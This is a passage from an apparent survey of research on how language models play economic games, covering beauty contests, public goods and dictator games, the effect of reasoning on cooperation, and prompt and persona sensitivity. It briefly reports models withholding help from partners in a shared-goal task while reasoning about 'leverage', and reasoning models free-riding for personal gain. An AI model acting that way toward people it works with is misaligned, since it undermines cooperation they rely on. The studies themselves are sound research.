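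In the money request game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other player gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

The table shows τ from the cognitive hierarchy model. The first three columns are beauty contests, with 11 players unless stated otherwise.

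| | Target 2/3 | Target 2/3, two players | Target 4/3 | Guessing game | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
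| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Reasoning models generally scored higher than standard ones. Kader and Lee left GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 out of the guessing game because they almost always failed to find the best reply even when told the opponent's guess. In the beauty contest, every model could find the best reply when told the others' guesses. The standard models' weakness in that game was predicting what the other players would do.

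The exceptions suggest that familiarity matters. When the target is 4/3 of the average, the level-k guesses are 50, 66.7, 88.9 and 100, the equilibrium. Reaching it from 50 takes only three steps, yet five of the six models had a τ of zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen contests in which the numbers go down. People also reasoned much more deeply than the models in the money request game, mostly choosing 17 or 18.

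The figures for people are not very stable, though. Their τ is zero in the standard beauty contest but 2.46 in a version that uses the median instead of the average, a change that affects the reasoning very little. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4's τ in the standard contest runs from 0 to 4.23. Small differences between entries in the table therefore mean little.

Kader and Lee also had models play ten rounds against copies of themselves, with the average revealed after each round. Almost all of them reached or came close to the equilibrium, and the reasoning models got there faster. This does not require deep reasoning, because guesses fall towards zero if every player simply takes two-thirds of the previous round's average, which uses only one step of reasoning per round.

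### Dominant strategies in the beauty contest

Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models 16 versions of the beauty contest and collected 50 answers from each model per version. The prompts described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and education as them. The models usually guessed lower than people had in the original experiments, and larger models guessed lower than smaller ones. In one contest, Llama models averaged 53.0 with 1 billion parameters, 34.1 with 70 billion and 17.7 with 405 billion.

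Other researchers have placed models below people. When Barak and Costa-Gomes asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to play, both answered 50, a level-0 choice, although people guess lower against models than against other people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* likewise puts model agents between level 0 and level 1. Prompt wording can also change a model's apparent level. When Alekseenko and colleagues replaced words in one prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, moving it almost exactly from level 2 to level 1.

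All five models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. With 18 players, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 23.3 on average against first-year students and 7.4 against the audience of a game theory conference. Guessing lower against experts makes sense in that case, because experts are likely to guess lower themselves. With two players, zero is a weakly dominant strategy and the opponent's skill is irrelevant, but the models still adjusted their guesses to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 22.6 against students and 5.5 against a conference audience.

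GPT-4o classified the 500 answers to the two-player versions and found none that explained that zero is dominant. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models failed to identify the dominant strategy, but a model can play that strategy without identifying it as dominant. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 against the conference audience, so it must have chosen zero most of the time. But it averaged 18.7 against students, which suggests that it had not recognised why zero is always safe.

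### Improving play by simulation

A program can also carry out the reasoning steps for a model. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) developed three ways of doing this and tested them mainly with Llama 2 70B.

In three methods, researchers first ask the model for a move many times and treat the frequencies of its answers as a level-0 strategy. At each later level, they ask the model how it would respond to moves drawn from earlier strategies. In two of the methods, a program then simulates games to find which responses earn the most and makes those responses more likely in the new strategy. One of these two methods responds only to the previous level, as in the level-k model, and the other to an equal mixture of all earlier levels. The third method adds the model's most common response to a growing list of moves and computes an equilibrium among them.

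The choice of method matters in games like rock-paper-scissors, where responding only to the previous level leads from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, while responding to a mixture can lead to a stable strategy. Kempinski and colleagues compared their methods with direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting in games that included auctions and contests over resources. Their methods produced stronger strategies that were less exploitable, meaning that an opponent who knew the strategy could gain less from it. But the program does the repetition and calculates the payoffs, so better play by the combined system does not mean that the model reasons more deeply.

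### Tests of 2026 models

Newer tests try to rule out memorised answers. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, also point out that many games cannot measure depth because different levels lead to the same action. Suppose two players claim items from a pile of ten and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the other four, and a level-2 player claims six, just as a level-0 player does.

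Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which almost every level of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different action. In a five-player game arranged in a ring, the correct choices are, in order, 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot succeed by subtracting the same number each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

When the prompt described the opponent's level, the last three models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but was nearly always within one level. Each reply it worked out was correct, but it usually stopped one step too early.

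The models did much worse in most games when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Accuracy stayed above 80% in a modified money request game, but fell to 55–66% in the ring game, 10–18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game.

The bargaining result may reflect the scoring more than the models. Each player asks for an amount from 1 to 20. If the total is at most 20, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80% of their request and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should ask for 19, so Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply. But they added noise to the past moves with a quantal response formula. With that noise, the opponent asks for 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. Against this opponent, asking for 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while asking for 15 earns about 10.5. The scoring would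 therefore mark a model wrong for replying well to the moves it saw. Distance from the correct level can mislead in the same way as distance from equilibrium.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measures models by their results in games instead of by their level of reasoning. Its program generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, which models are very unlikely to have seen in training. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra came first, with an estimated strength of 0.72 chips per game above the average model, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips per game below average. The ranking closely predicted results in six other kinds of game, including a market and a negotiation.

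The researchers could calculate the equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against a program that played the equilibrium, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made no costly error in 99.1% of its decisions. These results are strong evidence that the best models can now find good moves in unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that they play the equilibrium themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, but anyone who notices the pattern can beat them. Most of the models did not vary their moves as the equilibrium requires, although Shadarevian and colleagues found only small gains from exploiting this weakness one move at a time.

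Language models are still worse at predicting an opponent's strategy than at replying to a known one. When the prompt disclosed the opponent's exact strategy, the leading models replied almost perfectly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1 on a scale from 0 (the worst reply) to 1 (the best). When the strategy was hidden, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Some of this loss was unavoidable because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches. In these conditions, more reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results, but more planning was, in games that reward planning.

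Repeated games give a model more chance to learn about its opponents. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. At every size, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas people's contributions fall. The models cooperated less when the game had a known end than when it might continue indefinitely, yet they did not defect in the last round. Teo concludes that they associate a type of game with a level of cooperation and do not update that level as they play. These are fairly small models from an older generation, and Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models switched to defection in the last round.

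## Whether models that reason more behave less fairly

In a 2012 experiment, people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute than people who took longer. The psychologists who ran it called this "spontaneous giving and calculated greed", although later experiments on people have had mixed results. Li and Shirado (2025) looked for the same pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Most of the models they tested cooperated much less when they reasoned before answering. But the size of the effect differs a lot between developers, and it is small or absent in several newer models when they play repeated games.

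### Early evidence from the ultimatum game

Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, suspected that their earlier simulations of human players had failed because the model reasoned too poorly. They had GPT-4 divide 100 coins in the ultimatum game, with 1,000 simulated proposers for each version of the prompt. With a plain prompt, almost all proposers offered half. When the prompt included ten real human decisions as examples, some offered 40 instead. When each example also came with a reason, and the model had to give its own reason, the most common offers were usually 40 and 45.

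Kitadai and colleagues interpret this as a move towards the theoretical solution. The move is small, though, and 40% is also roughly what human proposers offer on average. A lower offer doesn't necessarily mean less concern for fairness, because the proposer may have worked out that the responder will accept 40%. Kitadai and colleagues also wrote the reasons given in the examples, which may have steered the model towards particular offers.

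### GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps

Li and Shirado began with a one-shot version of the four-player public goods game, in which players contribute either all of their 100 points or none. The prompt gave the model no goal. It stated that everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", was uncertain.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% when it had to write five or six reasoning steps first. Further steps made little difference, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. In another version, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

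The structured format required for the step-by-step answers probably didn't cause the drop in cooperation, because the reflection version used plain text and reduced cooperation about as much. The number of steps measures how much the model wrote and is a poor measure of how well it reasoned.

### Ten models in six games

Li and Shirado then compared standard and reasoning versions of models from five developers, running 100 trials for each model in each game. Three of the games measure cooperation: the dictator game, the public goods game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who receives double.

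The other three measure willingness to give something up to punish unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the model is the responder and states the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing, and can spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, the model sees one player take points from another and can spend 6 points to take 30 from the taker.

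The table shows the average number of points given in the dictator game, the average lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, and how often the models cooperated or punished in the other games.

| Model | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95% | 96% | 10 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 42 | 16% | 20% | 7 | 4% | 59% |
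| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96% | 100% | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30 | 3% | 2% | 8 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3% | 23% | 10 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 0% | 0% | 22 | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100% | 99% | 20 | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96% | 93% | 22 | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 | 100% | 64% | 28 | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 10 | 0% | 0% | 21 | 57% | 59% |

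The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, but the differences ranged from very small to almost total. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods trials, so a model can reason at length about a social dilemma and nearly always cooperate. Even without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more, although it gave away almost half its points in the dictator game.

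Whether the reasoning models are unfair also depends on whether they are compared with people or with standard models. In the dictator game, people give about 30% on average, and three of the five reasoning models gave between 28% and 32%. The standard models' nearly equal splits are further from human behaviour. In one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma, however, people cooperate about 37% of the time, and every reasoning model except Claude was well below that.

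The effects on punishment were mixed. The OpenAI, Google and Qwen reasoning models punished less in all three games, although Google's difference in the ultimatum game was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished less in the second-party game but slightly more in the third-party game. DeepSeek-R1 also demanded 22 points in the ultimatum game, while DeepSeek-V3 would accept 10.

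Li and Shirado always made cooperating or punishing option A, so a general shift towards option B would look like a decline in both. Such a shift cannot explain the results of the dictator game, where the model names a number, but it could have exaggerated some of the other differences.

### Groups that contain reasoning models

To see whether free-riding is profitable over time, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. They tested every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, with 100 runs per mix. After each round, they showed each model the others' choices and its own earnings. The prompts did not include the number of rounds.

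Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These totals appear to be gains over what the group would have had if everyone had kept their points. Each contribution of 100 adds 100 to the group's total, so the largest possible gain is 4 × 10 × 100 = 4,000. The GPT-4o groups achieved about 98% of that maximum and the o1 groups less than 19%, which fits o1's cooperation rate of about 20%.

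Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. If two GPT-4o players contribute and two o1 players do not, the pot of 200 becomes 400 and everyone receives 100. The GPT-4o players end the round with the 100 points they started with, while the o1 players have 200. A lone free-rider does even better, but if one of the other three also stops contributing, the free-rider ends with 200, the same as when everyone contributes. If two of them stop, the free-rider ends with 150.

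GPT-4o contributed less over time when it played with o1, and the decline was steeper in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. In evenly mixed groups, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. An o1 player could therefore earn more than its partners but less than a member of an all-GPT-4o group.

### Free-riding when players can punish

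*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and chose how many to contribute to that group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. Members of one group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each player in that group ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone in it contributes fully and nobody is punished, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

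The table gives the average contribution, the share of decisions that were free-riding, and the average payoff per round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Contribution | Free-riding | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
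| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every standard model. But among the three o3-mini settings, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. If reasoning itself made models selfish, contributions should have fallen. The free-riding column is less clear, and the figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run.

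High-effort o3-mini had the lowest average payoff, although it contributed more than the other reasoning models. Punishment may explain part of this, since it had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model, at 0.88, and each token spent on punishment removes three from another player. Its players also joined the group without the extra tokens about 30% of the time, which may have lowered their payoff.

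Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini with different game parameters and with the prompt rewritten as a story. Llama still mostly cooperated, and o1-mini still mostly defected.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including ten cooperation games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. Two models played both with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended thinking and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. Each version completed more than 500 trials, which would probably have been enough to detect a difference as small as six or seven points. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3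 (36.6% compared with 31.0%), whereas Li and Shirado found the opposite.

The standard versions also wrote some visible text while deciding, and GPT-4o's results suggest that a few written steps can be enough to reduce cooperation. Affonso may therefore have compared two kinds of reasoning instead of comparing reasoning with no reasoning.

The differences between developers were much larger. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%. These figures are not fully comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But when the opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%, so most of the gap is probably not due to the difference in opponents.

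Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its reasoning ability does. The matched pairs support this more clearly than the full set of models does, because it is not always clear which models count as reasoning models. For example, Affonso lists Gemini 3 Pro as a model without thinking, while *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies Gemini 3 as a reasoning model.

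De Melo and colleagues had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Among three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 3 52.3%. Three older models without built-in reasoning ranged from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude 3.5.

How often the reasoning models cooperated depended strongly on their partner, which can't be seen from these averages. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous program, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and 18% of the time with an exploitative one. Each program was the partner in half of the games, so the overall average was close to 50%. A model that cooperates with cooperative partners and protects itself from exploitative ones is arguably fairer than one that cooperates about half the time with everyone.

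A more direct test changes only the amount of reasoning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested Gemini models at four reasoning-effort settings in a prisoner's dilemma where the prompt included a score for how similar the other player was to the model. The pattern of cooperation was much the same at every setting, though with more reasoning the models switched more abruptly between defecting and cooperating as the score changed.

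The effect therefore no longer holds in general. It was large in several models from 2024 and early 2025 when they faced a single decision with an uncertain future. In repeated games of known length, reasoning makes little difference to how often newer models cooperate overall. But Affonso's cooperation games and de Melo and colleagues' game were all repeated, so newer models might still show the effect in a one-shot dilemma.

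### Why reasoning might reduce cooperation

Reasoning may simply help a model find the choice that earns it the most. If so, it should reduce cooperation where defecting earns the model more, increase cooperation where cooperating does, and make no difference where the selfish choice is obvious.

There is good evidence that reasoning models read payoffs better. De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the dominant strategy. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, while the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner who had defected. But the dictator game contradicts this explanation. A dictator can see without reasoning that giving points away leaves fewer to keep, yet giving fell in all five model families that Li and Shirado tested. DeepSeek-R1 also gave up points to punish the taker in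 every third-party trial, which a purely selfish player would not do in a single round. o1 cooperated somewhat more when everyone started with more points, although this does not change which choice is best.

Another possibility is that models treat the prompt as an instruction to maximise their own payoff, and that reasoning makes them follow this assumed goal more closely. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the models to maximise anything. But GPT-4o ended one of its five-step answers by considering uncertainty and its own self-interest, and o1-mini once described contributing nothing as the best way to "maximize personal gain". Such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice, but they show that this goal can appear in a model's answer when the prompt doesn't state it.

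If this were the whole explanation, reasoning models would keep everything in the dictator game. Qwen3-30B came fairly close, giving away 10 points on average. But o1 kept everything in only 16% of trials, and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always gave away between a fifth and a third. If the explanation is right, models should also cooperate when the prompt gives them a shared goal, and Li and Shirado cite earlier experiments in which this happened.

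Models that share a goal do not always cooperate, though. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), models worked towards a cooperative objective and could help each other without losing anything themselves, but some still withheld help. o3's private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". This looks more like a habit of bargaining than a calculation of self-interest, since withholding help saved the models nothing. GPT-4.1 mini almost never withheld help deliberately, but it still did badly because it was not competent enough at the task.

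Differences in training could also produce the effect, since GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how much they reason, as do DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. If training were the only cause, the effect should disappear when researchers switch reasoning on and off in a single model. It nearly disappears in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it persists in GPT-4o and in Qwen3-30B, where contributions fell from 64% to zero with reasoning on. Training differences between the paired models therefore don't fully explain the effect. Training may still determine what a model concludes when it reasons, which would explain why switching on reasoning affects Claude and Qwen so differently.

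Affonso's comparison of model generations also suggests that training matters a lot. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. If better reasoning reliably reduced cooperation, both developers' newer models should have cooperated less.

Li and Shirado suggest how training might create the original pattern. Human feedback rewards generous answers, which would make a model's immediate response cooperative. Developers first devised some reasoning techniques for competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models may apply the same competitive approach to games where everyone can gain. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the reasoning models cooperated perfectly in the harmony game, which suggests that they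 can at least recognise when players' interests coincide.

Cooperation can also collapse without explicit reasoning. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 87% of the time when it was given no history and 25% when it was given the previous 80 rounds. Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time regardless of the history. *Coopshift* (2026) followed seven families of open models through successive stages of training and found that the later stages amplify this loss of cooperation.

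Finally, Li and Shirado's prompts left the game's future uncertain, which may have hidden the benefits of reciprocity that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. If so, reasoning models should cooperate when they know that the game will continue, and some should defect in the last round.

Newer models largely behave this way. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. In the game used by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 once justified cooperating by pointing out that 19 rounds remained. GPT-5.2 mostly cooperated with generous partners in that game but always defected against them in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, even though it had nothing left to gain from their goodwill. Reciprocity can explain why reasoning models cooperate earlier in a game, but not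 why Claude cooperated in the last round.

o1-mini is harder to explain, since it free-rode heavily in a game that lasted 15 rounds. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the players new labels in every round, so no player could return a favour to a particular partner. Contributing was also expensive. With all seven players in one group, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, compared with 0.5 points for each point in Li and Shirado's game.

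## How wording, personas and training change a model's play

A model that gives away half its money in the dictator game may have a stable preference for equal shares. It may also be reproducing something from its training text, or reacting to a detail of the prompt that has nothing to do with the game. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from one set of answers, so they vary one thing at a time and check whether the model's choices change. Many models' choices change a lot, sometimes in response to variations that should make no difference.

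### One dictator game in many versions

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten equivalent versions of the dictator game and ran each ten times on eight models. By default, the model had $10 to divide, and its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) described it as a helpful assistant. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit separately, with eight versions of each. The models answered in free text and then converted their own answers into numbers, which is a weakness because a model that misreads the game may also misread its answer.

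Most models usually gave half, while people give about 28% on average in the meta-study that Einwiller and colleagues cite. When models departed from half, they mostly gave more, and only Qwen 2.5 7B tended to keep more. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed very close to half regardless of the wording, amount or unit, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic. It gave away a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people give a smaller share. It also gave away a far larger share of "BTC" than of "Bitcoin", although both names mean the same currency.

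Short system prompts usually changed little, but the long system prompts of the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous. The same model can run in many products with different system prompts, so a result from one set-up may not apply to another. Claude seems to follow a stable rule of splitting equally, though it may have memorized that rule. Gemini's generosity depends on the system prompt, so no single level describes it.

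### Languages and the size of the numbers

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that runs the same game with different models, languages, payoffs and personalities. The researchers used it to collect 72,000 decisions from four models in five languages. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. Two cooperators got 2 each, and two defectors got 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

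The OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to cooperate more in English, while penalties stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, all the models cooperated most in French, and no language was the most cooperative in both games.

The models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. They cooperated more when the penalty for mutual defection rose from 6 to 8, and defected more when the penalty for mutual cooperation also rose, from 2 to 5.

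Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change any player's best reply or the game's equilibria. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, using the FAIRGAME prompts and the same five languages. Five models played 10,000 games against copies of themselves. The prompt told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish.

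The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers. The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. At multipliers of 0.1 and below, no penalty exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, up to 0.1 | Persona effect, 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
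| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. Average cooperation across all five models varied by only 15 points, because some models cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others cooperated less. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok were among those that cooperated more, which contradicts quantal response models. These predict fewer mistakes with larger payoffs, which should have moved every model towards defection.

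Most of the change happened at multipliers of 1 or less. Han and colleagues suggest that payoffs below 1 are rare in training text and that models split them into different pieces of text, though their experiment cannot confirm this. A result for GPT-4o also suggests that the written numbers matter more than the stakes. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) kept the points in their games fixed and changed only each point's dollar value. GPT-4o played much the same whether a point was worth $0.50 or $5,000.

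Describing payoffs as losses or as things the player already owns can also affect play. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding the item's value is a dominant strategy in these auctions. On average, models bid 2.67 below that value with the standard description, 3.44 below when the description emphasised losses, and 3.40 below when it emphasised ownership. Explaining how the payoffs worked led to better bids than either change of framing.

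### Personas and explicit goals

Strangely, Qwen and Grok cooperated far more when the prompt called them selfish, and all five models did so when the numbers were very small.

One possible explanation is that the models mistook the penalties for rewards. The game would then still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped. The option that Han and colleagues count as cooperation would earn 10 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, while the other would earn 6 and 0. A selfish player who misread the game this way would appear to cooperate, and a cooperative one would appear to defect.

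There is some evidence for such a mistake, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. But these two languages can't explain all of Qwen's reversal. Even a complete reversal in both, with no effect in the other three, would average only −40 points. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study of payoff scaling, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were small.

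Huynh and colleagues also ran a three-player public goods game. The prompt described payoffs as gains and included worked examples. In this game, the selfish persona worked as expected, with GPT-4o never contributing and Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributing only about 1% and 2% of the time. With the cooperative persona, GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both.

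A model that follows an assigned persona shows that it can play a role, but this is weak evidence of how it plays without one. When Buscemi and colleagues assigned players the identities of Adolf Hitler and Mahatma Gandhi, "Hitler" always betrayed and "Gandhi" always cooperated. The models were clearly using information about the two men as well as the payoffs.

Telling a model to pursue its own payoff has mixed effects. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that models reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. But when Lu and colleagues used a prompt that described GPT-4o as purely self-interested, it still cooperated at a high rate and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games, even without that description,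 so the goal a model assumes by default can affect its play more than the goal in its prompt.

### Remembered answers

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested directly whether models remember the games that researchers give them. They asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for two games. The models were right 75–100% of the time for the beauty contest but almost never for the less famous money request game.

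Eight models then played the money request game 1,000 times each. Almost all of the advanced models asked for 20 or 19 (levels 0 and 1), while people most often ask for 17 (level 3). In the beauty contest, models had looked at least as sophisticated as people. The difference suggests that recall had made their reasoning look deeper than it was.

Some of the poor play had other causes. The bonus went to the player who asked for one less than the other, but two Claude 3 models sometimes got this backwards. Claude 3 Opus also explained some of its high requests as fairer because they would let the other player gain more. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply when prompted in Chinese than in English, and telling GPT-3.5 that it was a "rational" or a "human" player changed the numbers it chose.

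Rewriting a famous game may not stop a model from recalling what it has learned about it. Buscemi and colleagues turned the prisoner's dilemma into a story about plane-crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together, and replaced the numerical payoffs with consequences such as starvation. The models cooperated about as often as before. When asked, they correctly identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma, so the test could not show whether they cooperated because they tend to or because they knew the game.

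Teo expresses the argument that models retrieve textbook solutions, while people deviate from them, as two equations:

human choice = classical solution + δ

model choice = classical solution

The classical solution is whatever standard theory prescribes for the game, and δ (delta) is the gap that people's limited calculation leaves. In unfamiliar games, models have to calculate too, and Teo expects gaps there as well, but with a different pattern from people's. Teo proposes four tests for whether a gap has a human pattern:

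- **Conditional dependence.** The gap varies with features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable.
- **Distributional asymmetry.** The gaps lean in the direction that a known mechanism, such as loss aversion, predicts.
- **Path-dependence.** In repeated games, a player's earlier choices help predict the next one, even after accounting for the state of the game.
- **Paraphrase-robustness.** The gap stays about the same across at least five wordings of the game.

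Equal splits in the dictator game are hard to fit into this theory. It predicts a gap of zero for Claude 3 Haiku, but the model's gap is about 50% of the money, compared with about 28% for people. Teo expects answers based on recall to vary with the wording, yet Claude's gap barely changed across ten wordings. People, meanwhile, sometimes reverse their choices when a problem is described differently.

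Estimates of social preferences show the same generosity. Lu and colleagues used an extended version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which *a* measures the dislike of being behind and *b* the dislike of being ahead. They estimated *a* at 0.04 and *b* at 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for 112 people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) puts *b* at 0.54 for Google's Gemma, which accepted almost any offer in the ultimatum game. Under the original formula, both models would give away half in the dictator game.

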